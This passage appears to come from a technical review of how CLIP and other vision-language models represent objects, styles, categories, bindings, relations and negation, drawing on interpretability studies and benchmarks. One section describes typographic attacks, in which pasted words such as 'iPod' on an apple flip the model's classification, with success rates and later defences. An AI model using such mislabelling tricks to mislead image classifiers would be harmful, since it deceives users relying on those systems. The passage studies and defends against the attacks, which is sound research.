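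CLIP also seems to distinguish kinds of objects better than ways of depicting them. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025) used 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. When matching paintings with their summaries, the best model ranked the right match first 82.8% of the time. The best result for naming a painting's style was 45.7%, although there are far fewer styles than paintings. Many mistakes confused similar styles, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism, which people also mix up. The summaries also mentioned style and period, so the higher score does not come from subject matter alone.

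### Photograph, drawing and written name

The best-known evidence for recognition across formats comes from individual neurons. A *neuron* in an artificial network is a unit that outputs a number, its activation, for each input. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied neurons near the end of CLIP's image encoder, mostly in one mid-sized model. They examined each neuron in three ways:

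1. They collected the images from a dataset that activated it most.
2. They used an algorithm to generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible.
3. They turned English words into pictures of text and noted which words activated it most.

Researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable, meaning that the results for each neuron pointed to one theme. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

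A neuron's strongest activations can be misleading, so for a few neurons the researchers also labelled hundreds of images by hand across the whole range of activation. One neuron responded most strongly to flags and country names from part of Africa, but its medium activations, which were much more common, were mostly responses to content about people's ethnicity.

The most famous example, the Spider-Man neuron, responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, comics and drawings of the character, and a picture of the word "spider". An older image network has a neuron that responds to photographs of people's faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

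Goh and colleagues compared this with a 2005 discovery by Quiroga and colleagues, who recorded from single neurons in epilepsy patients. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name. Neuroscientists sometimes call such neurons *concept cells*.

The comparison between CLIP's neurons and human ones has limits. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron also responds to real spiders and to other heroes and villains from the films, and its Donald Trump neuron also responds, more weakly, to Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues thought the term "concept neurons" might encourage people to overinterpret the results. They preferred to compare the neurons with topics, which group words that tend to occur together. Responding to associated things doesn't by itself distinguish CLIP from the brain, though, since Quiroga's group also described a human neuron for *Star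 Wars*.

Memory is a clearer difference. Quiroga said the exciting thing was that the brain connects what a person sees with a rich store of memories. Goh and colleagues left this out of the quotation in their main text because they considered it less relevant to their work. But connecting her face to memories is a large part of what a person does in recognising Halle Berry. CLIP processes each picture separately and has no earlier encounters to recall.

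It is also unusual for a concept to have its own neuron. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP often recognised the researchers' own photographs as taken in San Francisco, yet they found no neuron for the city. The absence of a dedicated neuron is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a concept.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* measures how neurons affect the model's output through later layers, rather than what activates them. This effect was significant for each neuron on fewer than 2% of images, and the researchers could describe it with a small set of texts. The selectivity that Goh and colleagues found therefore seems to affect CLIP's answers.

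A language model can have neurons that respond to visual concepts without joint training on images and captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* took a language model trained only on text, left it unchanged, and connected it to an image encoder through a single linear layer trained to turn images into text. Neurons deep inside the language model responded to particular visual concepts and had a systematic causal effect on the captions. The language model evidently already had units for these concepts, and the new layer only had to let images activate them.

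### The apple labelled "iPod"

Because many of CLIP's neurons respond to writing, a word in an image can change how CLIP classifies it. The standard example is a Granny Smith apple with a paper label reading "iPod". Given a list of class names to choose from, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. Goh and colleagues call this a *typographic attack*.

To measure how often such attacks succeed, they pasted a short text eight times onto each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the top answer switched to the intended class. The pasted text changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels.

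| Pasted text | Intended class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in the Alignment Newsletter that CLIP may label an apple with an "iPod" sign on it as an iPod because the task is ambiguous, rather than because it confuses things with their names. The user supplies the picture and asks which class name completes the caption. "iPod" is a reasonable answer, because people often write captions that repeat the words in a picture. On this interpretation, the embedding may well represent the apple, the paper and the word, but none of the available captions describes all three.

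Shah later reported that better prompts greatly reduce these errors, and concluded that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it. The results with these prompts show that the embedding holds information about the apple, but not that CLIP represents "iPod" as something written on the paper rather than an iPod somewhere in the picture. To show that, CLIP would have to score "an apple with a label saying iPod" higher than "an iPod with a label saying apple", and telling these captions apart depends on combining concepts correctly.

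The ambiguous question also can't explain the success rates in the table, because Goh and colleagues obtained them with linear classifiers that were fitted to ImageNet photographs and don't use captions. Only one of the four texts, "shark", comes from the name of its class, and nobody would caption a photograph of a dog "piggy bank" because it has dollar signs on it. The classifier probably gives that label because it relies on a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". ImageNet's photographs rarely pair an object with the wrong word, so relying on that neuron rarely caused errors in training.

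Both interpretations are partly right. Shah's explains why CLIP names the word when it has to choose one class name, and the classifier results show that some of CLIP's features mix objects with words associated with them.

Later work suggests that reading and seeing are nevertheless separable inside the model, so it does not represent apples and the word "apple" only as one thing. In *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (2022), Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau found directions in the embedding that encode spelling, and removed them while keeping most of the information about natural images. In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues traced the processing of written text to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the image. Switching these heads off made CLIP more resistant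 to misleading labels, with very little loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Animals in unusual places

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't part of the concept. For example, water is a shortcut for recognising ducks. The Waterbirds test measures reliance on backgrounds by showing the same birds on different ones. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives these accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP.

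| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The background evidently matters, since moving waterbirds to land lowers CLIP's accuracy by 18 points. But the birds matter more. A classifier that used only the background would get every waterbird on land wrong, and CLIP gets 70% of them right.

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and Chen (2024) argued that existing tests might overstate CLIP's robustness because their designers had targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They therefore collected CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist. For each animal, one group of photographs shows it on a common background, such as a polar bear on snow, and the other shows it on a plausible but less common one, such as grass.

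CLIP models were much less accurate on the unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet models sometimes held up better. Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP relies on spurious features at least as much as ordinary classifiers do, and argued on theoretical grounds that its training objective can't make it more robust. Larger models and better training data did help.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that the division of the photographs into easy and hard groups depended on CLIP's own accuracy. If researchers choose backgrounds on which CLIP does badly, a drop in its accuracy is partly guaranteed, whatever the cause. The comparison with ImageNet models is also unfair, because nobody selected the hard pictures for those models' mistakes. Wang and colleagues had good grounds to suspect that earlier tests favoured CLIP, but their own test puts it at a disadvantage.

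In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. They used a segmentation model, which finds the outlines of objects, to cut out each animal and put it on plain grey. This shrank CLIP's gap between the two groups from 15.0 percentage points to 8.5, so the background accounts for about two fifths of it. The rest presumably comes from differences in the animals themselves, such as their pose or how much of them is visible.

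Rubinstein and colleagues also used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an outline as an extra input, and the gap only fell from 17.0 points to 15.2. This is weaker evidence against a background effect, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background, and they note that backgrounds continued to affect it slightly. The grey cut-outs also have a flaw, because the researchers used the correct label to choose the animal's outline, picking the region that CLIP scored highest for that label. This probably made little difference, since the remaining gap was almost the same, at 8.8 points, with a method that doesn't use the label.

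The dispute affects later research that uses the same photographs. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that change a model's image embeddings, uses the common backgrounds for training and the unusual ones for testing. Even a method that removed every trace of the background should leave part of the gap between the two. *Concept Regions Matter* offers COVAR, a set of controlled variants of pictures, as an alternative. Waterbirds has a similar advantage because only the background changes.

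*From What to How* reports that CLIP resists misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers do, but this finding needs the same scrutiny. The test's distractors include 50 known artefacts of the ImageNet dataset, which a classifier fitted to ImageNet is especially likely to have learned. Which model seems to rely more on shortcuts depends a good deal on whether the test contains shortcuts that CLIP tends to learn or ones that ImageNet models do.

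Using the background to identify an animal isn't always a mistake. A birdwatcher who sees a small dark bird beside a stream has good reason to think it might be a dipper. But the birdwatcher wouldn't call the stream a dipper after the bird had flown away. Accuracy on photographs that all contain the animal can't show whether a model would make that mistake.

### Whether a robin is a bird

Goh and colleagues found signs of a taxonomy in CLIP. They fitted an ImageNet classifier that used only three neurons per class on average. It performed poorly, with the right class among its top five answers 56.4% of the time, but it was simple enough to inspect. One neuron counted as evidence for the American robin, the jay, the stork and other birds, another for several breeds of dog, and another for string instruments. The groupings matched ImageNet's own hierarchy only very approximately, and one cluster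 consisted of things connected with water.

A neuron that responds to both robins and jays is weak evidence that CLIP treats a robin as a kind of bird, because the two look alike and a neuron for beaks and feathers would also respond to both. The neurons for places don't fit a hierarchy well either. If they tracked which places contain others, a picture that points to the West Coast should activate both a West Coast neuron and one for the United States in general. Usually the West Coast neuron responds and the general one stays inactive.

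Zhirui Chen's thesis *Robin, a Type of Cat* (2025) uses the text encoder for a more direct test. It embeds phrases such as "robin, a type of bird" and uses similarities between embeddings to measure whether one term falls under the other. The thesis compares five contrastive image-text models with seven contrastive text-only models. The text-only models were generally better, possibly because CLIP-style encoders get no ordinary language training, but the image-text models were better at telling a true category ("robin" and "bird") from a sibling ("robin" and "cat").

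Many generative multimodal models start from a language model that is also available separately, so researchers can compare the two to study what training with images adds. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven such pairs. They gave both models in each pair a written description of a scene, without a picture. If the description mentioned a dog on a surfboard, they might ask whether the scene contained any mammals. A model got credit only if it also correctly answered four more questions, each of which replaced "mammals" with an unrelated category, such as fruit.

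The model with image training did better in six of the seven pairs, although the test was entirely in words. To explain this, Qin and colleagues considered whether image training improves the model's knowledge of categories or its use of the knowledge it already has.

They found little sign of better knowledge. When they asked the models directly, for example whether it is true that a cat is a feline, the two models in most pairs performed about equally well. They also compared how the two models arrange concepts internally, by calculating the similarity between every two concepts in each model. The two sets of similarities had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 in every pair. The two models also matched the WordNet hierarchy about equally well, with correlations of around 0.4.

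The differences appeared when the concepts occurred in a task. In the one pair of models that Qin and colleagues examined in detail, greater similarity between "dog" in the description and "mammal" in the question predicted a correct answer better in the model with image training than in the one without. The model with image training also separated true category relations from false ones more clearly in its representations of whole questions. This supports the second explanation, although the researchers did not alter these representations to see whether the answers changed.

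It is less clear why training on images should help with a written test. Qin and colleagues found that the image-trained model did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines, than on visually diverse ones, such as animals in general. The effect of visual similarity was 0.52 (standard error 0.19), compared with 0.23 (0.17) for the text-only model. They take this as a sign that the image-trained model benefits from visual similarity in particular. But only the first effect is statistically significant, and the standard errors are large enough that the two effects may not differ.

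Besides pictures, the extra training typically includes many questions and answers about scenes, which could improve answers to written questions about scenes even without any images. To separate the effect of the pictures from that of the questions, researchers would need to train a language model on the same questions with written descriptions in place of the pictures. The language models in the pairs were also small, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger current models may gain less from image training, or gain something different.

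## Combining concepts: objects, properties, relations and negation

A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. To tell them apart, a model has to represent which colour goes with which shape. This is an example of *binding*, which means representing which property or role belongs to which object. Relations also require binding, since "the dog is chasing the cat" and "the cat is chasing the dog" mention the same animals in different roles.

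*Compositional generalisation* is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar concepts. A model that has seen red cubes and blue spheres, but never a blue cube, generalises compositionally if it can recognise a blue cube. Evans's generality constraint is a similar requirement on thoughts. Recognising a blue cube that is alone in a picture doesn't require binding, because the blue can't belong to anything else.

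A *bag-of-words representation* records which concepts are present but not how they fit together. Suppose a model has one vector for each concept and represents a scene by adding them up. Then

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{red}}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{cube}}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{blue}}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{sphere}}=\mathbf{v}_{\text{blue}}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{cube}}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{red}}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{sphere}}$$

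because the order of addition makes no difference. The two pictures have the same embedding, so any caption has the same cosine with both. A better caption or text encoder can't help, since the image embedding has already lost the difference.

A model could represent such scenes in other ways, with different strengths.

| Way of building the embedding | Separates the two scenes | Handles colour-shape pairs missing from training |
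|---|---|---|
| Add the vectors for red, cube, blue and sphere | No | Yes, with one object per picture |
| Learn a separate vector for each kind of object, such as "red cube", and add those | Yes | No |
| Combine each colour with its shape by a general rule, then add the objects | Yes | Yes |

The general rule can't be addition, but multiplication works. In a toy example with single numbers, let red be 1 and blue −1, and cube 1 and sphere −1. Adding all four numbers gives 0 both for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere and for a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. Multiplying colour by shape within each object before adding gives (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2 for the first picture and (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −2 for the second.

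### New combinations that need no binding

CLIP generalises fairly well to new combinations of familiar objects. The 2025 paper *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* selected test photographs whose combinations of objects never occurred in the pretraining data. The frequencies of the individual objects in that data accurately predicted CLIP's performance on them. So CLIP can recognise a dog next to a toaster even if the two never appeared together in its pretraining data, provided each appeared often enough.

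A model that can combine concepts it learned separately needs much less data, because it doesn't have to see every combination in training. The list of 4,029 concepts that Udandarao and colleagues drew up for their frequency study allows about 8.1 million pairs, and no dataset covers all of them well. But a model can recognise a new pair by treating the caption as a bag of words, because the vectors for "dog" and "toaster" add up to a good match for "a dog and a toaster" whichever is on the left. A bag of words is also enough for Kempf and colleagues' sketches of objects that CLIP had seen only in other styles, since each needed only one object and one style. A model can therefore generalise well to new combinations and still be unable to bind properties and relations to the right objects.

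### Winoground

In 2022, Thrush and colleagues published Winoground, which tests whether models can match images to captions that use the same words in a different order. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions, and a model scores all four image-caption pairs. The model passes the *text* test if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, the *image* test if each caption scores higher with its own image, and the *group* test if it passes both.

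If the four scores were random, a model would pass the text test and the image test each a quarter of the time. It would pass the group test one time in six, because both correct pairs have to score higher than both wrong ones, and four of the 24 possible rankings satisfy this. In *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, Bhattacharya (2026) gets a group baseline of 6.3%, which is the text and image chances multiplied together, but the two tests aren't independent.

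His results, in per cent, show how far models have come:

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, a generative model from 2023 | 45.3 | 36.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a generative model from 2025 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 62.8 |

CLIP's image score is well below chance, as we would expect if the two captions had nearly the same embedding. CLIP would then tend to prefer the same image for both captions, and so get one right and one wrong.

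The test measures more than binding. Diwan and colleagues examined the failures later in 2022 and found that some items are hard because the wording is ambiguous or the important detail is difficult to see.

### Tests that a model could pass without looking

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger test, with over 50,000 cases, in which a model has to choose between a photograph's caption and a rearranged version of it. BLIP, another image-text model, chose "the grass is eating the horse" over the correct caption with 81% confidence. They concluded that such models behave like bags of words. They also fine-tuned CLIP using captions with swapped words, and the resulting model, NegCLIP, did much better on the test.

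In 2023 Hsieh and colleagues pointed out that a language model could solve much of this test, and others like it, without any pictures, because many of the wrong captions were implausible or clumsy, as in the example of the hungry grass. Their replacement, SugarCrepe, uses fluent wrong captions that a language model wrote and people checked. They filtered the captions until text-only models did no better than chance.

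This objection mainly affects high scores. BLIP's mistake looks worse, if anything, because the sentence alone gives the answer away. But a model fine-tuned on scrambled captions may have learned to reject odd sentences, which would raise its score without improving binding. Kamath and colleagues raised a related objection in 2024, that the tests don't check whether a fine-tuned model still accepts a reworded caption that remains true.

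In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP with NegCLIP on SugarCrepe and BiVLC. BiVLC adds a second image to each item and uses the group score. The figures are percentages.

| | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, all items | 50.0 | 73.0 | 83.6 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped elements only | 50.0 | 63.3 | 76.6 |
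| BiVLC, swapped elements only | 16.7 | 13.7 | 18.7 |

Most SugarCrepe items create the wrong caption by replacing or adding a word, so a model can often solve them by detecting that the picture doesn't contain what the new word describes. Items that swap words require binding, which means matching properties and relations to the right objects, and when the test includes a second image, even NegCLIP scores barely above chance.

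### Newer models and a changed metric

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scores 62.8% on Winoground, which is far above chance but more than 20 points below the human score. Bhattacharya raised this to 66.0% by using a program to extract relations such as dog–chasing–cat from each caption and letting the model discard those it could not find in the image before it answered. A simpler version of this method lowered LLaVA's score from 27.5% to 20.3%. The Qwen results are somewhat uncertain because the paper describes the scoring in one place as a comparison of embeddings and in another as the probability of answering "yes". The model is also small, so its score is weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

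Bhattacharya also swapped the subject and object in the captions and scored Qwen's answers as before. The group score fell to 43.0%. When the swap turns one caption into the other, a model that fully respected the roles should usually choose the pairing that is scored as wrong. The result suggests that Qwen only sometimes uses the roles, although an automatic swap doesn't reverse the meaning of every Winoground caption.

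*Test-Time Matching* (2025) put the previous best result at 58.75%, from GPT-4V with elaborate prompting, and argued that the standard metric underestimates models. Its alternative, GroupMatch, treats each item as a single matching problem. Two images and two captions allow only two one-to-one pairings, and the model is right if the correct pairing has the higher total score. If $\mathbf{v}_1,\mathbf{v}_2$ are the image embeddings and $\mathbf{t}_1,\mathbf{t}_2$ the caption embeddings, all of length 1, this requires

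$$\mathbf{v}_1\!\cdot\mathbf{t}_1+\mathbf{v}_2\!\cdot\mathbf{t}_2-\mathbf{v}_1\!\cdot\mathbf{t}_2-\mathbf{v}_2\!\cdot\mathbf{t}_1=(\mathbf{v}_1-\mathbf{v}_2)\cdot(\mathbf{t}_1-\mathbf{t}_2)>0.$$

Whatever the two images share cancels out, as does whatever the two captions share. A model that scores one caption slightly higher for every image fails the ordinary test but can still pass this one.

According to Bhattacharya, this approach, combined with further training on the test items themselves, gave GPT-4.1 a score of 91.4%, above the human score of 85.5%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the method uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images, and under GroupMatch random scores would be right half the time. People might also have done better with that information. The higher scores do show that models often have some information about the right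 pairing that the standard metric doesn't detect.

### Negation

A bag-of-words representation of "a street without cars" includes cars, so it matches a street full of them. Training does little to correct this, because people rarely write captions about what a photograph doesn't show.

In 2025 Alhamoud and colleagues tested negation with about 79,000 examples drawn from photographs, videos and medical images. Models had to find images that matched a query such as "a beach with no people", or pick the correct description from several, some of which contained negations. CLIP-style models often did no better than chance. Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negations raised recall on negated queries by 10% and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 28%. This suggests that CLIP's original training captions were one cause of the poor results, though the gains may partly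 reflect familiarity with the form of the new captions, as with NegCLIP.

Language models have trouble with negation even without images. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) paired ordinary questions with negated versions for which the original answer would be wrong. The eight models tested, including the current GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. When they did, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. The experiment doesn't show how these models handle negated questions about pictures, but it makes it unlikely that adding a language model to an image encoder is enough to solve the problem.

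### Information that the comparison loses

CLIP's embeddings can contain binding information despite its low scores. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of test. In a *cross-modal* test, CLIP compares a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle with the correct caption and with one that swaps the colours, and it can't reliably identify the correct one. In a *uni-modal* test, a probe can often recover which colour belongs to which shape from the image embeddings alone or the text embeddings alone.

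The same three researchers, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, looked for the reason in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (May 2026). They estimated a vector for each kind of object, such as a red cube, by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contain one, then tried to rebuild the embedding of each two-object scene by adding its two object vectors. In one set of computer-generated pictures, the sums accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation in CLIP's image embeddings, depending on whether the researchers estimated a separate vector for each position. For text embeddings, the figure was about 90%.

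The object vectors can also be swapped. Subtracting the vector for a red cube from a scene's embedding and adding the one for a blue cube gives nearly the embedding of the same scene with a blue cube in place of the red one. A newly trained probe could still identify 85% of the objects in CLIP's image embeddings after the researchers removed the vectors for individual colours and shapes, but almost none after they removed the object vectors.

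So CLIP's embeddings are sums, mostly of objects rather than of separate colours and shapes, and the two cube-and-sphere scenes can therefore have different embeddings. But this difference doesn't depend entirely on training. The probe identified objects with 96% accuracy from CLIP's image embeddings and with 71% accuracy from those of an untrained encoder with random parameters. Almost any network produces different embeddings for different pictures, and a probe can learn to use the differences.

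The extra information in the object vectors is also a fairly small part of the embedding. With a separate vector for each position, colours and shapes alone accounted for 71% of the variation in the image embeddings, compared with 84% for objects. A probe can pick out the small part that distinguishes a red cube and blue sphere from a blue cube and red sphere, but cosine similarity depends on the whole embedding and is probably dominated by the concepts the two scenes share.

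### From concepts to objects

For the comparison to work, the image encoder and the text encoder would have to turn "red" and "cube" into "red cube" in the same way. Uselis and colleagues tested whether CLIP does this by any simple rule. They trained a small network to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested the predictions on objects left out of the training scenes.

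The predicted embeddings showed which colours and shapes were in the new scenes, with accuracy above 80% once training covered more than 30% of the objects. They were much worse at showing which colour belonged to which shape. For image encoders, accuracy on this never exceeded 20%, even with a wide network and most of the objects in training. CLIP seems to combine concepts differently from one combination to the next, as if it had memorised each kind of object separately. If so, its image and text encoders have no shared rule to keep them in agreement on new combinations.

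The researchers offer this as a likely explanation of CLIP's failures, and it accounts well for those on rare combinations. It accounts less well for CLIP confusing a black dog and a white cat with a white dog and a black cat. The web has plenty of pictures of all four animals, so both encoders had many chances to memorise them.

To find out whether any model of this type can learn to bind, Uselis and colleagues trained small ones from scratch, with about 20 million parameters per encoder. They kept CLIP's main features (two separate encoders, one vector per input and a contrastive loss). In the main experiments, the scenes were sequences of symbols instead of pictures. Each scene contained up to two objects, and every test object was a combination the model had not seen in training.

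| Number of possible objects | Share seen in training before new ones worked reliably |
|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% |
| 2,500 or more | about 30% |
| 125,000 | between 30% and 40% |

In the largest case, accuracy on new objects went from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30% to 40%. The small models had learned a simple rule. Formulas that multiply concept vectors predicted their embeddings well, but addition alone did not capture which concepts belonged together. Across about 500 trained models, those that handled new objects best also fitted the multiplicative formula best. The same formula hardly worked for the objects in CLIP's embeddings.

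The experiment shows that binding can be learned with a contrastive loss and one vector per scene. It is unclear whether web data could ever provide the necessary coverage. Even with 125,000 possible objects, the models needed training on about 50,000 of them, spread evenly over colours and shapes. People photograph brown dogs far more often than purple ones, and natural pictures have far more kinds of property than these scenes did.

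### The same encoder with a language model

The most direct way to separate the information in an encoder's output from CLIP's use of it is to give the encoder to another system. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP image encoder that its developers left unchanged while they trained the rest of the model. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) compared LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP on What'sUp, a set of matched photographs that differ only in where one object is relative to another, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. A model passes a pair if it chooses the right caption for both photographs.

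| | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, first set | 1.9% | 93.2% | 25% |
| On or under | 23.3% | 52.4% | 25% |
| Left or right, second set | 10.8% | 97.1% | 25% |
| In front or behind | 7.8% | 52.9% | 25% |

CLIP got 1.9% of pairs right (first row) and 49.0% of individual photographs, which is about chance. Together, these figures imply that it chose the same caption for both photographs in roughly 94% of pairs. Moving the object hardly affected its answer, so the 1.9% doesn't mean that it systematically confuses left and right. LLaVA got nearly every pair right with the same encoder, so the encoder's output must contain the object's position.

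Li and colleagues then changed one thing at a time to find out what made the difference. The next table gives results for the first left-or-right set.

| Version | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned on LLaVA's training data, with captions that exchange left and right as wrong answers | 1.0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned to use a vector for each image patch and its position | 22.3% |
| LLaVA, retrained with a cheaper method | 68.9% |
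| The same, but with only CLIP's summary vector as input | 8.7% |
| LLaVA as an embedding model, with a question | 95.1% |
| LLaVA as an embedding model, without a question | 0.0% |

Training data alone did not help, and neither did a stronger text encoder. The patch vectors are necessary, since LLaVA fails without them, but not sufficient, since CLIP with patch vectors still scored slightly below chance.

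The last two rows are the most informative. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA into a model like CLIP, which produces one vector for the image and one for the caption, and trained it with a contrastive loss. It did as well as ordinary LLaVA when the instructions for embedding the image included the question, and failed completely when they did not. LLaVA's advantage therefore does not come from generating text. A single vector can encode the relation between a mug and a plate if the model is given a question about that relation before it embeds the image. CLIP embeds the image without any information about the captions, and its one vector mostly encodes which objects are in the picture.

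The experiments were limited to a single CLIP encoder, and the researchers fine-tuned CLIP instead of training it from scratch on better data. LLaVA's advantage was much smaller for "on or under" and "in front or behind" than for left and right, so its language model doesn't recover every relation equally well.

### Measuring binding in bits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, put the contrast between the summary vector and the patch vectors into figures. Let $O$ be the list of objects in a scene, $F$ the list of features such as colours and shapes, and $Z$ a model's representation. The *entropy* $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before one sees the representation, in bits, and $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information about objects in the representation is

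$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z),$$

and subtracting the information about features, $I(F;Z)$, leaves the part that concerns binding alone.

Suppose a scene is equally likely to contain either a red cube and a blue sphere or a blue cube and a red sphere. Both scenes have the same colours and shapes, so the one bit of uncertainty is about which colour belongs to which shape. A representation that binds each colour to its shape provides the full bit, but a bag of words provides none of it because it is identical for both scenes.

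Huang and colleagues used probes to estimate the remaining uncertainty in several kinds of vision transformer. In scenes with several objects, the summary vector contained less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together contained almost all of it. The first figure could be too low because probes can miss information, though the researchers tried several types. Most of the binding information in the summary vector depended on products of the vector's numbers, which fits the argument that binding requires more than addition.

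### Matching phrases to regions

Miranda and colleagues kept the encoders of CLIP and its successors and changed only how images are compared with captions. Their method cuts the image into many overlapping crops and divides the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", with the full caption included as another phrase. It then finds the crop that best matches each phrase and averages the scores.

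They tested this on computer-generated scenes in which two objects swap colour, size or material, or two groups of objects swap counts. The next table gives group scores. Random scoring would produce 16.7%.

| | Colour | Size | Material | Quantity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| CLIP with phrases and crops | 76.5% | 4.7% | 15.7% | 2.5% | 24.9% |
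| SigLIP 2, largest version | 6.0% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| SigLIP 2 with phrases and crops | 96.2% | 18.1% | 91.7% | 19.7% | 56.4% |

Miranda and colleagues take this as evidence that the main problem is the comparison of whole embeddings. They are right about the practical failure, but their method doesn't show that CLIP's embedding of the whole scene binds colours to objects. A tight crop around the cat contains one animal and one colour, so a bag-of-words representation is enough to identify a black cat in it. The cropping does the binding by separating the objects before they are encoded. This would also explain why the method hardly helps with size, since whether a cube is the large one depends on the other objects, which the crop removes.

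A second experiment avoids this problem because the encoder processes the whole image once. A small trained network then compares the patch vectors with the vectors for the caption's words. On the same test, CLIP's average rose from 1.4% to 15.1%, which is still no better than random scoring. Perception Encoder, a model from 2025, improved from 8.5% to 30.0%. A different comparison can therefore extract some binding information, and the amount available depends on the encoder.

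Fine-tuning the encoders improved scores on SugarCrepe and BiVLC but left scores on this test almost unchanged, at 1.9% or less for CLIP. NegCLIP scored 1.8%. Any gains from training on swapped captions of ordinary photographs did not carry over to images of cubes and spheres.

### Position as an index

Generative models have to solve the same problem inside the language model. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) shows how one of them, Qwen2-VL-7B, does it. The model received pictures of coloured shapes on a grid, each with an unfinished description such as "This is an image with a red square and a", and had to add the missing object.

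The model does this in three stages:

1. In the early and middle layers, the words "red square" pick up the position of the red square in the picture.
2. In layers 18 to 21, a group of attention heads uses this to work out the position of the object that the description hasn't mentioned yet.
3. In layers 21 to 27, other heads use that position to fetch the colour and shape from the matching image patches.

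Position thus serves as an index, much as a row number in a table links a name to an address. Assouel and colleagues call the mechanism *symbol-like* because the index doesn't depend on what is at the position. They confirmed its role by exchanging the position codes of two objects in layers 21 to 28, while leaving the colours and shapes alone. The model then named the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases.

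The same mechanism accounts for many of the model's mistakes. Position codes were weaker in pictures whose objects shared colours and shapes. With 16 objects, the model's accuracy was 79% when their features varied and 59% when they shared many. Replacing the weak position code at the end of the prompt with an average one from the varied pictures raised the 59% to 70%, closing about half of the gap. The researchers don't know why shared features weaken the codes. They tested one model on tidy grids, so it is also unclear how position codes would work for overlapping objects, such as a cat lying partly behind a dog.

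### Long captions

Models also do worse as captions get longer, and researchers have usually blamed the difficulty of combining more parts. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues measured how much this difficulty contributes in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (September 2026). They wrote captions for 5,000 photographs and made wrong versions by changing one element, for example "sofa" to "chair". They then compared two tasks. In one, a model had to prefer the full caption to every wrong version. In the other, it had to make the same distinctions one at a time, with short captions such as "There is a sofa in the image."

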